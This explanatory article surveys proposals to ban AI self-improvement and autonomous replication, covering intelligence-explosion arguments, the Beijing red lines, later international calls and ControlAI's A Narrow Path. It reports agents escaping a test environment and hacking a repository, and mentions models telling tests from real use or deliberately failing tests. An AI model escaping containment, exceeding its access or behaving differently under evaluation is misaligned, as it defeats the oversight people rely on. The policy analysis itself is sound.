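# Banning AI self-improvement and autonomous replication

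## What it means to ban a function of an AI system

A function ban prohibits a particular AI capability, behavior, or use, regardless of the system's general ability. Most proposed function bans aim to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power that humans cannot take back. The proposals most often target AI systems improving AI systems and AI systems copying themselves without permission. Scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 included both in a public statement, and by 2026 the idea had appeared in bills in Britain and the United States. The main alternative is a general-capability ban, which prohibits every system above some overall level of ability. It usually targets superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks.

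### How developers build, improve and copy a model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with expert advisers from over 30 countries, describes the process. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. "Compute" usually means both the chips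 and the amount of calculation they perform. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the product is a large file of numbers.

A model on its own only turns an input into an output. An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a memory, a web browser and a computer it can operate, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The software that connects them is called scaffolding.

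"Improving an AI" can therefore mean doing a bigger training run, cleaning the data, inventing a better learning algorithm, adding more post-training, writing better scaffolding, or letting the finished model calculate for longer before it answers. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, which means that much of the improvement is made to models that already exist.

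Copying is simpler. Someone moves the file of weights to another machine with enough suitable chips and runs it. Companies do this constantly to serve many customers, and anyone can do it when a developer publishes the weights. To copy itself, an agent would need access to its own weights, a computer to put them on, and the scaffolding that makes it an agent. A developer can also pass on a model's abilities without copying its weights, through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have passed on a good deal of ability this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A drafter would need to settle in advance whether an agent that distilled itself into a new model had made a copy.

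### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same faster. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Those who want to ban the loop doubt, in effect, that the machine would be that docile.

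In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later laid the argument out in steps. He reasons that if people build human-level AI, AI above the cleverest human will follow, and that this will in turn lead to AI as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems, which a critic may deny. Each step also holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster or active prevention. A ban on AI improving AI is a deliberate defeater in this sense, so its supporters can accept Good's reasoning entirely and still hope to stop the conclusion from coming true.

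Writers differ widely on what counts as self-improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the widest definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which includes everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, even if the loop fizzles out. By that definition, self-improvement has already begun, in a small way, with AI that helps write code for new AI systems or finds a faster method of multiplying matrices. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that AI systems can improve their successors through data, or through many agents dividing up the labour, as well as through code and designs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) is stricter. It requires that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, and a growing share of AI labour in research does not prove that this is happening. A drafter has to choose between a wide definition, which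 covers what AI companies do every day, and a strict one, which may cover nothing until the loop is already running.

Ord's mathematics bears on that choice. Economists often model the loop with the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the AI's capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly existing capability feeds back into further progress. Capability grows exponentially if r equals 1 and more slowly if r is below 1. If r is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which the modelled capability becomes infinite. (Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally.) The equation leaves out the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once round the loop. Ord shows that, however large the gain per cycle, there can be an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If this is right, a rule that kept one slow human step in every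 cycle would exclude the most explosive case without forbidding AI help. It would not exclude growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, which could still be harmful.

### Replication, breakout and takeover

Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains computers and runs working copies of itself on them without human approval. Breakout means that an AI system leaves the computing environment its operators confined it to, such as a sealed test machine. The two often appear together, but either can happen alone. An agent might break out of its test machine and read a file on someone else's server without copying itself. Another agent with a legitimate account at a cloud provider might start ten copies of itself without breaking out of anything.

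Neither event is a takeover. Bengio and colleagues use the broader term "loss of control", which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, to mean that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". In a takeover, regaining control is impossible and the systems also hold decisive power. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the abilities for loss of control on this scale but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. The case for banning replication is therefore that it is a step towards such an outcome. An AI that runs in one place can be switched off, at least in principle, but this may not be possible if it has copies on machines nobody has listed.

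### Banning a function and banning a level of ability

One alternative to banning a function is to limit the compute used to develop a system. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed that states prohibit any AI system, civilian or military, whose development takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetical steps. Developers using between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations would have to show that they followed safeguards such as information security and third-party audits. Miotti acknowledges that these thresholds are an imperfect proxy for capability. Member states would review them at least once a year, because better algorithms are expected to let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute. The definition of superintelligence mentions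 AI development only as one of the fields in which such a system might outdo humans.

The compute limits apply regardless of what a system does. They would prohibit a model that only forecasts the weather if its training took 10²⁵ operations, but not an agent that copied itself across the internet if its training took little enough compute. (Miotti leaves states free to add their own rules about dangerous capabilities.) The limits do give inspectors something to count, and the draft obliges states to report how much advanced hardware they have and where. But the growing gains from post-training and from compute used when a system runs weaken the link between that count and what a system can do.

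Under a function ban, by contrast, the weather model is lawful at any size, but someone must find out what each system can do or has done, which counting chips will not show. A government can adopt both kinds of rule, and A Narrow Path, ControlAI's 2024 plan, combines them. Which kind better fits the risk of takeover is disputed.

### Ability, act and use

Proposals for function bans often use the term red lines for boundaries that no AI system or developer may cross, as opposed to risks to be managed. *AI red lines*, a March 2025 World Economic Forum article by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of an expert council, sorts these lines into two groups. Some concern harmful uses, meaning what people do with AI, such as the European Union's limits on AI video surveillance. Others concern harmful behaviours, meaning what an AI system does whether or not anyone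 asked for it. For instance, an agent must not spy on people through their webcams, even if that would help it with a legitimate request. Russell and colleagues expect governments to enforce limits on use mostly by punishing offenders afterwards, as they do with other human conduct. For behaviours, they think design requirements before release may also be necessary.

That leaves out a target which matters a great deal for replication and self-improvement: what a system is able to do, before it has done anything and before anyone has asked. Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI systems from copying themselves. It could write the rule in any of these forms:

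- Ability: no one may build or run an AI system that is able to obtain computers and start a working copy of itself on them without human help.
- Act: no AI system may start a working copy of itself without its operator's approval, and the operator answers for any breach.
- Use: no one may use an AI system to place copies of it on computers whose owners have not agreed.

The ability rule permits only systems that would fail if they tried to replicate themselves. A developer can breach it without knowing it when a training run happens to produce the skill, and so can a hobbyist who adds better scaffolding to a published model. To test for the ability, an evaluator would give the agent its own weights, some money and a closed network, and watch whether a second copy starts. Success would prove the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence, because better scaffolding might have made the difference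 and because, as Bengio and colleagues report, it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use. The ability is also hard to separate from ordinary work. Software agents routinely install large models on rented servers, and an agent that can do this for a customer can probably do it for itself. Removing the ability might therefore mean removing much of what makes the agent useful, which would bring the function ban close to a general-capability ban.

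Under the act rule, a system may be fully able to copy itself as long as it does not do so, and a company may run as many copies as it likes. The rule addresses the AI system, but a court cannot fine software, so the text also has to name the operator. Proof of a violation would come from network logs or from finding the copy. By then the copy exists, and penalizing the operator does not switch it off. It is also unclear what counts as "approval". In one case that seems likely to arise, an engineer tells an agent to keep a website running at all costs, and the agent starts a second copy of itself on a spare server. One can argue either way about whether the engineer approved the copy.

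The rule against use applies to people who deliberately set an agent loose, and a prosecutor would look for the instructions they typed. It does not cover a system that copies itself without being told to, which is the case that worries people who fear an AI takeover.

A ban on autonomous replication naturally targets the act, because nobody wants unauthorised copies. Companies do want better AI systems, however, and deliberately use AI to improve them. A rule against unapproved acts would miss nearly all of this work, because companies approve it from the start, so a drafter has to target the use or the ability.

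Russell and colleagues say a good red line should be clear, prohibiting behaviour that can be defined and measured. Breaching it should be obviously unacceptable, a severe harm by common standards, and it should apply universally across contexts, places and times. They also want compliance to take real engineering, well beyond filtering a system's outputs. They list nine possible lines, without advocating that any become law, and concede that some fall short. For example, whether an AI has "advised" on a weapon of mass destruction depends on the user's intent and prior knowledge.

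"No self-replication" is first on their list and does fairly well on the tests, but the article words it in two ways, as "unauthorized self-replication" and as a ban on AI systems that "autonomously create copies of themselves". An agent whose owner has told it to add copies of itself whenever traffic rises would breach only the second. AI improving AI is not one of the nine items on the list. The test it would be least likely to pass is obvious unacceptability because, as Ord notes, the leading companies increasingly talk, with hope as well as fear, of having AI do more of the work of building its successor.

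## The 2024 Beijing statement and the calls for red lines that followed

On 10 and 11 March 2024, AI scientists and governance scholars from China and the West met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The hosts were the Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, according to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The participants included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report; Hongjiang Zhang and Huang Tiejun, the academy's founding chairman and its chairman at the time; and the governance scholars Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. They discussed research agendas and possible regulation on the first day and ended it with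 a joint statement, which they presented to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. The organisers say the officials were enthusiastic, but report no commitment from them.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines and describes the list as incomplete. The first is that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". The others rule out systems that unduly increase their own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or can consistently mislead designers and regulators about whether they might cross the other four lines. The line on deception supports the others, because a test for self-copying is unreliable if the system can hide that ability.

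### The line on copying and improvement

The clause on copying bans being "able to" copy "without explicit human approval." Because this combines an ability with an unapproved act, a lawyer could read it in at least three ways.

On the strictest reading, the model must lack the skill. On the loosest, "able to" means "allowed to", and a system crosses the line only by copying or improving itself without anyone's agreement. A third reading, perhaps the closest to the wording, makes ability depend on access as well as skill. A model may know how to install itself on a server but be unable to do so because it cannot read the file that holds its weights and a person must unlock every new machine. A developer could then comply by building locks, without removing the skill, but this would work only as long as the locks held. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment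 and hacked Hugging Face, a repository for AI software, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

The words "and assistance" require more of a company than "approval" alone, since an engineer can approve a training plan without helping to carry it out. On a natural reading the clause requires both, so a person must do some of the work each time. This is close to requiring a slow human step in every cycle, which according to Ord's mathematics would rule out the most explosive kind of growth. It would have that effect only if the assistance took time and the AI could not proceed without it.

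The group also extended the line to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Without those words, a company could argue that a model that builds its successor has not improved *itself*. Under this wording, an agent that distils itself into an equally able student model counts as having copied itself, but one that trains a small spam filter does not. The line sets no similar threshold for "improve". An agent that rewrites its own instructions or saves a better tool for next time has modestly improved itself, and many ordinary agents do this.

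How much of current AI development would cross the line depends on how the line is interpreted. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the RAND research institute, notes that several leading companies say AI generates most of their new code. It adds that no system the companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), this means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. The first two rows of the table describe work of this kind, and the last two are hypothetical.

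| Practice | If the line bans the skill | If the line bans the act |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes code for its successor; engineers review the code and run the training | Allowed, unless the model could do the whole job alone | Allowed |
| A model does most of a research task from one prompt, under a supervisor | Allowed, unless the model could build its equal alone | Allowed, if supervising counts as assisting |
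| An agent could install itself on a rented server but never does | Crosses the line | Allowed |
| An agent trains a model as able as itself after an engineer types "yes" | Crosses the line | Crosses the line: the engineer approved but did not assist |

So a ban on the act would allow nearly all current AI-assisted development, at least until supervision becomes too slight to count as assistance. Under a ban on the skill, today's systems would probably comply with the part of the clause about improvement, because none seems able to build its equal unaided, but they may well violate the part about copying, which takes skills very close to those used in ordinary installation work.

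The evidence for "probably" comes mostly from the companies. Sarma and colleagues point out that the leading labs do not report systematically on how much of their research they have automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. An outsider would need those figures to tell whether a company had crossed the line.

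To enforce the red lines, the Beijing group wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. It also wanted access to global markets to depend on whether a country's rules meet a common standard, as judged by an international audit. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, using rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This is very hard when a line bans a skill, because the developer must prove that the system lacks it, but easier when a line restricts access, because engineers can at least inspect the access controls. The group also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

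### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Eighteen months later, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly, two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations had signed at launch, according to its press release, and the totals have since passed 300 and 90. Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Xue and Hadfield all signed. So did employees of companies that the red lines would bind, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer.

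The organisers give examples of possible red lines but say that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line, and that scientists and diplomats will have to agree on the definitions together. Six examples concern uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, and four concern what the organisers call behaviours. One of these four would prohibit companies from developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

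The organisers present this as the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but the wording differs from the Beijing clause. The new version covers "development and deployment", which are things a company does, so a court would have someone to hold responsible. The word "significantly" sets a minimum level of improvement, which the Beijing clause lacked, and presumably exempts agents that make small edits to their own instructions. However, the new version drops "assistance", which means that human sign-off may be enough. It also drops the extension to new systems of similar or greater ability, and a company could now argue that the rule doesn't apply when its model builds a different model. "Capable of" keeps the rule aimed at ability. The organisers even define behaviours as what AI systems "can do", whereas Russell and colleagues, writing for the World Economic Forum, had meant what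 a system actually does.

The next steps that the organisers suggest would start talks by the deadline but would not put a prohibition into force. States would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva that July would set out a clear list. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would take up a resolution that welcomed the lines and invited negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing states would open negotiations on a treaty.

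In the campaign's first months the organisers held six workshops in five countries, and they report that the same six areas of risk came up at every one: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and the safety of children. They see this as a sign of growing agreement on what is unacceptable. It is some evidence of that, but people can agree that losing control of AI would be terrible and still disagree about whether a company may let a model train its successor. A treaty would have to resolve that disagreement. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* gave a simpler reason for scepticism, which was that the United States and China, home to the most powerful models, were unlikely to pause to enact red lines.

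One critic objected that the examples left out the most important red line, a ban on superintelligence. If a system surpassed people as far as people surpass animals, the critic argued, separate bans on particular weapons or on self-replication might do little to contain it. The critic also wondered whether the organisers had avoided the subject to win signatures, and whether the omission would make superintelligence seem a topic for cranks. The organisers replied that governments also need to stop the precursors of such a system, and that the red line on self-improvement is meant to do this.

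The reply is reasonable if self-improvement is the only practical way to reach superintelligence, or by far the fastest. It does not help if human researchers could get there with ordinary tools and more chips. It also gives the line more weight than the campaign does, because the line is only an example that the campaign has not endorsed.

The critic was not satisfied either. AI companies already use models to write code, help design hardware, run evaluations and grade the outputs that train other models, and distillation is arguably a kind of self-improvement too. If the red line covers only fully autonomous self-improvement, a company could keep a person in the loop to rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, and an intelligence explosion might hardly slow down. If the line falls at some intermediate degree of autonomy, somebody must measure how autonomous a company's research is. The critic proposed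 testing AI agents on long real-world tasks, such as running a small business, and drawing the line at a level of performance regardless of research method, which amounts to a ban on general capability enforced through a benchmark. The organisers and the critic wanted to stop the same system, but a regulator would need inspectors inside the research process to enforce the organisers' line. Enforcing the critic's line would require a test that predicts danger and that a model cannot deliberately fail.

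### The statements of September 2026

In September 2026, Bengio called for a ban on *fully autonomous* recursive self-improvement. BOL News, a Pakistani broadcaster, paraphrases him as arguing that AI systems should not be free to develop more capable successors independently if this could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. This is narrower than the line he had supported in Beijing, which requires human help every time. It would not cover projects in which people still did a meaningful part of the work.

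OpenAI used almost the same category that month. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". A ban on something that nobody is doing restricts a company little, which may be a reason to adopt it now. The two positions differ on who decides. Under OpenAI's wording, "we" could judge whether self-improvement is safe, although the company adds that the choice must also depend on informed democratic decisions. Bengio wants outside constraint. In an interview on 15 September, published by The Straits Times as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he compared the challenge to that of nuclear weapons and called for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards.

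Some people who replied to Bengio online doubted that anyone could enforce his ban, because governments would have to monitor training systems and computing infrastructure around the world. It may be even harder to tell how much of the work humans are doing, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether forty engineers are directing the experiments or one is approving them.

Twenty-two political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, organised the call with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Stubb's office published it. The other signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the president of the European Commission. The signatories wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies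 for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders mention neither self-improvement nor replication. They do cite AI systems that got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, so they were concerned about breakout. But their text only calls for governments to meet when a threshold is crossed, and it prohibits nothing. As the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call is not binding, specifies no technical thresholds and creates no agency.

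The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom in *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb said he would personally like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left its form open so as not to put off governments wary of the UN. He singled out the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents and the lethal use of autonomous systems.

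Three days later CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, a group that organises meetings on AI safety for diplomats, welcomed the leaders' call and added the specific demands it lacked. In the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), they mainly ask governments to "limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". The wording of this condition is nearly identical to OpenAI's. But companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and the groups want governments to turn those limits into one common, independently verified threshold. They also want an authority with enforcement powers, auditors who choose the scope of their own tests and may publish the results, and mechanisms for shutting systems down in a crisis.

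The authority they propose would cover "internal deployment", meaning a company's own use of a model. This matters because recursive self-improvement would happen inside companies. The heads of state asked for testing before deployment, and if that means only release to the public, a company could use an untested model for months to design the next one without breaking the rule.

Mark Brakel went further in his response to the heads of state. He is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence and that had also signed the civil-society statement. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) wrote that countries should press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe, a demand he credited to Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. He also opposed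 any law that would shield AI companies from liability, and asked countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between China and the United States.

Brakel's words "immediately" and "use" imply that companies already practise recursive self-improvement. The civil-society groups write about the dangers of *crossing* a threshold, as though it still lay ahead. OpenAI says that the fully autonomous kind does not exist yet. All three can be right because they use the term differently. CityNews found that some leading companies apply it to any feedback from AI into model development, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CityNews that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A limit would therefore restrict current work only under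 the broader definition.

The institute has since made clear that it holds something like the wide view. *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), published on 18 November as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, says that the "recursive loop is in full swing". It cites Anthropic's filing for the sale, which credits Claude with over 90% of its own code, and a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI had sped up the company's development by a factor of nearly two. These figures show heavy use of AI and a real acceleration, but not that the acceleration is feeding on itself, which a stricter definition requires.

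Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, says Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too. Without such laws, a company that stopped would leave the work to its rivals.

The September texts from the heads of state, the civil-society groups and Brakel omit copying, the other half of the Beijing red line. This is odd, because unauthorised copying is much easier to define than self-improvement, and hardly any company would argue for the right to do it. The likely explanation is that the campaigners were responding to the many warnings about self-improvement that AI companies gave in those weeks.

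### What governments have agreed

The United States and China were not among the 22 signatories in September. Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either, as The Jakarta Post noted in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). By 24 September, more than 27 heads of state and government backed the call, according to AI Safety Connect.

The organisers of the Global Call answer the objection that the big powers are missing by pointing out that middle-sized countries and campaigners produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 even though the largest military powers refused to join. The comparison is only partly reassuring. A mine ban does some good wherever it applies, because each country that joins lays fewer mines. But recursive self-improvement, if it happens, will probably happen in a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, and a treaty without those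 two countries would bind almost nobody able to breach it. The coalition could still make access to its markets conditional on compliance, as the Beijing group proposed, though the heads of state did not ask for this. With the European Union on board, such a condition would matter to American companies.

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk directly. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, their governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold another high-level exchange on the risks and benefits of advanced AI by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, as *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff,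 2026) explains. The dialogue is therefore not a negotiation about banning systems that far exceed human ability.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new AI dialogue between the US and China would let each side warn the other promptly of serious incidents, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control.

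An incident channel could be useful if an agent escaped from an American laboratory and started running copies of itself on Chinese servers, because the two governments would need to act within hours and neither could switch off all the copies alone. But the channel would be used only after a line had been crossed. Testing before release, like the heads of state's call, might not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

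Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This resembles a red line on use and goes somewhat beyond the two countries' 2024 agreement that humans must control nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI remains under human control.

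None of these accounts mentions a limit on AI systems that copy or improve themselves. In late November, about five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, the appeal by heads of state was the closest thing to the international agreement the campaign had asked for, and it contains no prohibition. Opposition in Washington goes beyond the wording. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and VOA quotes him describing the technology as "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people have to watch.

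## A Narrow Path, ControlAI's plan of 2024

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, seven months after the Beijing statement. The Beijing group had named its red lines but left most of the detail to governments. ControlAI tried to supply that detail, including national licences and an international inspection system.

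*A Narrow Path* assumes that AI could cause human extinction, and asks what response would solve that problem for at least 20 years without one country imposing it on the others. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, who had proposed the global compute cap a year earlier, explained the 20-year figure in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He expected superintelligence within three to 15 years if nobody intervened. The lower number follows forecasts by company leaders, and the higher one allows for the possibility that bigger training runs stop paying off and progress has to come from better algorithms. Governments build institutions slowly, so he thought a much shorter ban would end too early.

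He also uses the number to make the planning rigorous. Anyone who claims that a plan will hold for 20 years has to check, as one checks a proof, that all the measures together would last that long, and cannot rely on a feeling that each helps a little. By that standard one gap can defeat the plan, because a company that found it could build superintelligence within the 20 years. It is therefore fair to test the rules against awkward cases, though doing the same to a public appeal would be pedantic.

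The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, called Safety, countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from developing AI that people cannot control. Phase 1, Stability, would add international bodies so that the national rules survive competition between states. Miotti models these on the control of nuclear material. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would track large stocks of AI chips, as inspectors track uranium, and check that each country enforces the rules. It would also keep the most dangerous systems from spreading, so developers could not publish the weights of systems above some level of capability. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would work out how to measure intelligence, and engineers would build powerful AI as a tool under human control.

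The science planned for Phase 2 explains much about the rules in Phase 0. Miotti points out that nobody has a unit of intelligence, much as nobody had a good measure of temperature until a few centuries ago. Developers know that ten times the compute will give a more capable model, but they cannot predict which skills it will have. If a reliable scale existed, a legislature could set a maximum reading and need few other rules. Without one, A Narrow Path needs several rules that make up for one another's gaps.

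### The four conditions

Phase 0 rests on four conditions:

- No AIs improving AIs.
- No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment.
- No unbounded AIs, meaning systems whose developers cannot say in advance what they will and will not be able to do.
- A limit on the general intelligence of AI systems, so that none becomes superhuman at general tasks.

The plan mixes different kinds of ban. The rules on self-improvement and breakout are function bans, and the limit on general intelligence is a general-capability ban. The rule on unbounded AI is strictly neither, because a developer breaks it by not knowing enough about its own product.

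Each condition covers a case that the others miss. A company's human researchers could use ordinary tools and an enormous number of chips to build a system that outperforms people at everything, without any AI improving another. If that system were sealed off and its abilities well documented, only the limit on general intelligence would forbid it. The breakout rule applies to a model that can get from its test machine onto the internet, even if it is only about as able as a good network administrator and so falls far below that limit. The rule on unbounded AI covers a model that seems harmless in testing but turns out a year later to be good at something dangerous. The rule on self-improvement is mainly about speed, because a lawful model that ran AI research around the clock might produce an unlawful successor before any regulator noticed.

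Miotti argues for the two function bans because every other safeguard would fail if an AI escaped or was used to improve AI. Limiting one system achieves little if people can use it to build another without the limit, and containment is useless if the system can escape. The rule on unbounded AI supports both bans, because a developer who cannot say what a model is able to do cannot show that it is unable to escape or do AI research.

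Unauthorised copying, the other half of the Beijing line, is not among the four prohibitions. The breakout rule would cover an agent that escaped to install itself elsewhere, but it might not cover one that started copies of itself through a legitimate cloud account, since that is not a breakout. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief for governments, includes "unauthorised replication" among the capabilities a regulator should prohibit, but its detailed list of prohibitions repeats the same four.

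The brief also describes how ControlAI would limit general intelligence without a scale for measuring it. The regulator would rely on benchmarks and three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which Miotti's treaty of 2023 would have prohibited development altogether. Cloud providers and data centres would need the second if they run at more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, so the licence would cover even facilities that would need years for such a run. The third covers applications built on a licensed model, and approval would be automatic unless the application makes the model significantly more capable. This licence addresses the large gains a model can make from scaffolding and post-training after the expensive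 part of its development is finished.

The four prohibitions would also apply below these thresholds. If a small model could escape its environment, its developer would be breaking the law even though training it required no licence. The regulator could withdraw licences, delete the system and prosecute the developer.

### The rule on AIs improving AIs

A Narrow Path allows AI systems to contribute something to the development of their successors, but calls for this feedback to "remain slow and supervisable". It prohibits AIs from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". To exclude ordinary software from the rule, it coins the term "found system" for an AI that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. The term covers the weights of ChatGPT but not a spreadsheet program.

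Put together with Miotti's account of it, the rule comes down to three questions about any piece of work:

1. Is the helper a found system? Hand-written programs may improve AI as much as anyone likes. That includes the training algorithm itself, which adjusts the weights of a network but which people wrote.
2. Is the thing it helps to improve a found system too? Miotti describes the rule as one against "grown" AIs improving other grown AIs, so a language model may tidy up the code of an accounting package.
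3. Does the helper play a major role?

The plan illustrates the third question with a few examples, and Miotti added others in the interview.

| Activity | Result | Given in |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, corrects typos | Allowed | Plan |
| A model writes a trivial function | Allowed | Plan |
| An AI system transcribes a meeting of AI developers | Allowed | Interview |
| Nvidia uses AI to help design chips | Not covered | Interview |
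| A researcher at OpenAI improves its models with code that a language model wrote | An edge case | Interview |
| GPT-4 helps considerably with the development of GPT-5 | Prohibited | Interview |
| A language model trains itself by optimising its own parameters | Prohibited | Plan |

The plan's examples are two extremes: correcting a typo, which makes no difference to how well a network learns, and a model that does all the work of training itself. Most of what engineers do with AI lies somewhere between, and the interviewer asked about one such case, the researcher at OpenAI. Miotti called the case interesting and said that looking deeper into a legal definition always turns up more edge cases. He acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic already used their current models to speed up the engineers working on the next ones. He thinks the danger grows as people delegate more to a machine they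 do not understand. In his view, companies should have protocols against full recursive self-improvement and teach their staff that it is dangerous, and the courts can deal with the remaining cases.

"Major" could refer to at least three things: the share of the work the AI does, the effect of its contribution, or who makes the decisions. A company under investigation would argue for whichever reading suited it. Miotti's phrase about GPT-4 helping "considerably" suggests effect, while his remark about delegation suggests decisions. Suppose one model types nine-tenths of the lines in a training program that engineers designed, and another proposes a ten-line change that makes training twice as efficient. The first model has the major role by share of the work, and the second by effect. If decisions are what count, neither does, as long as engineers choose what to keep.

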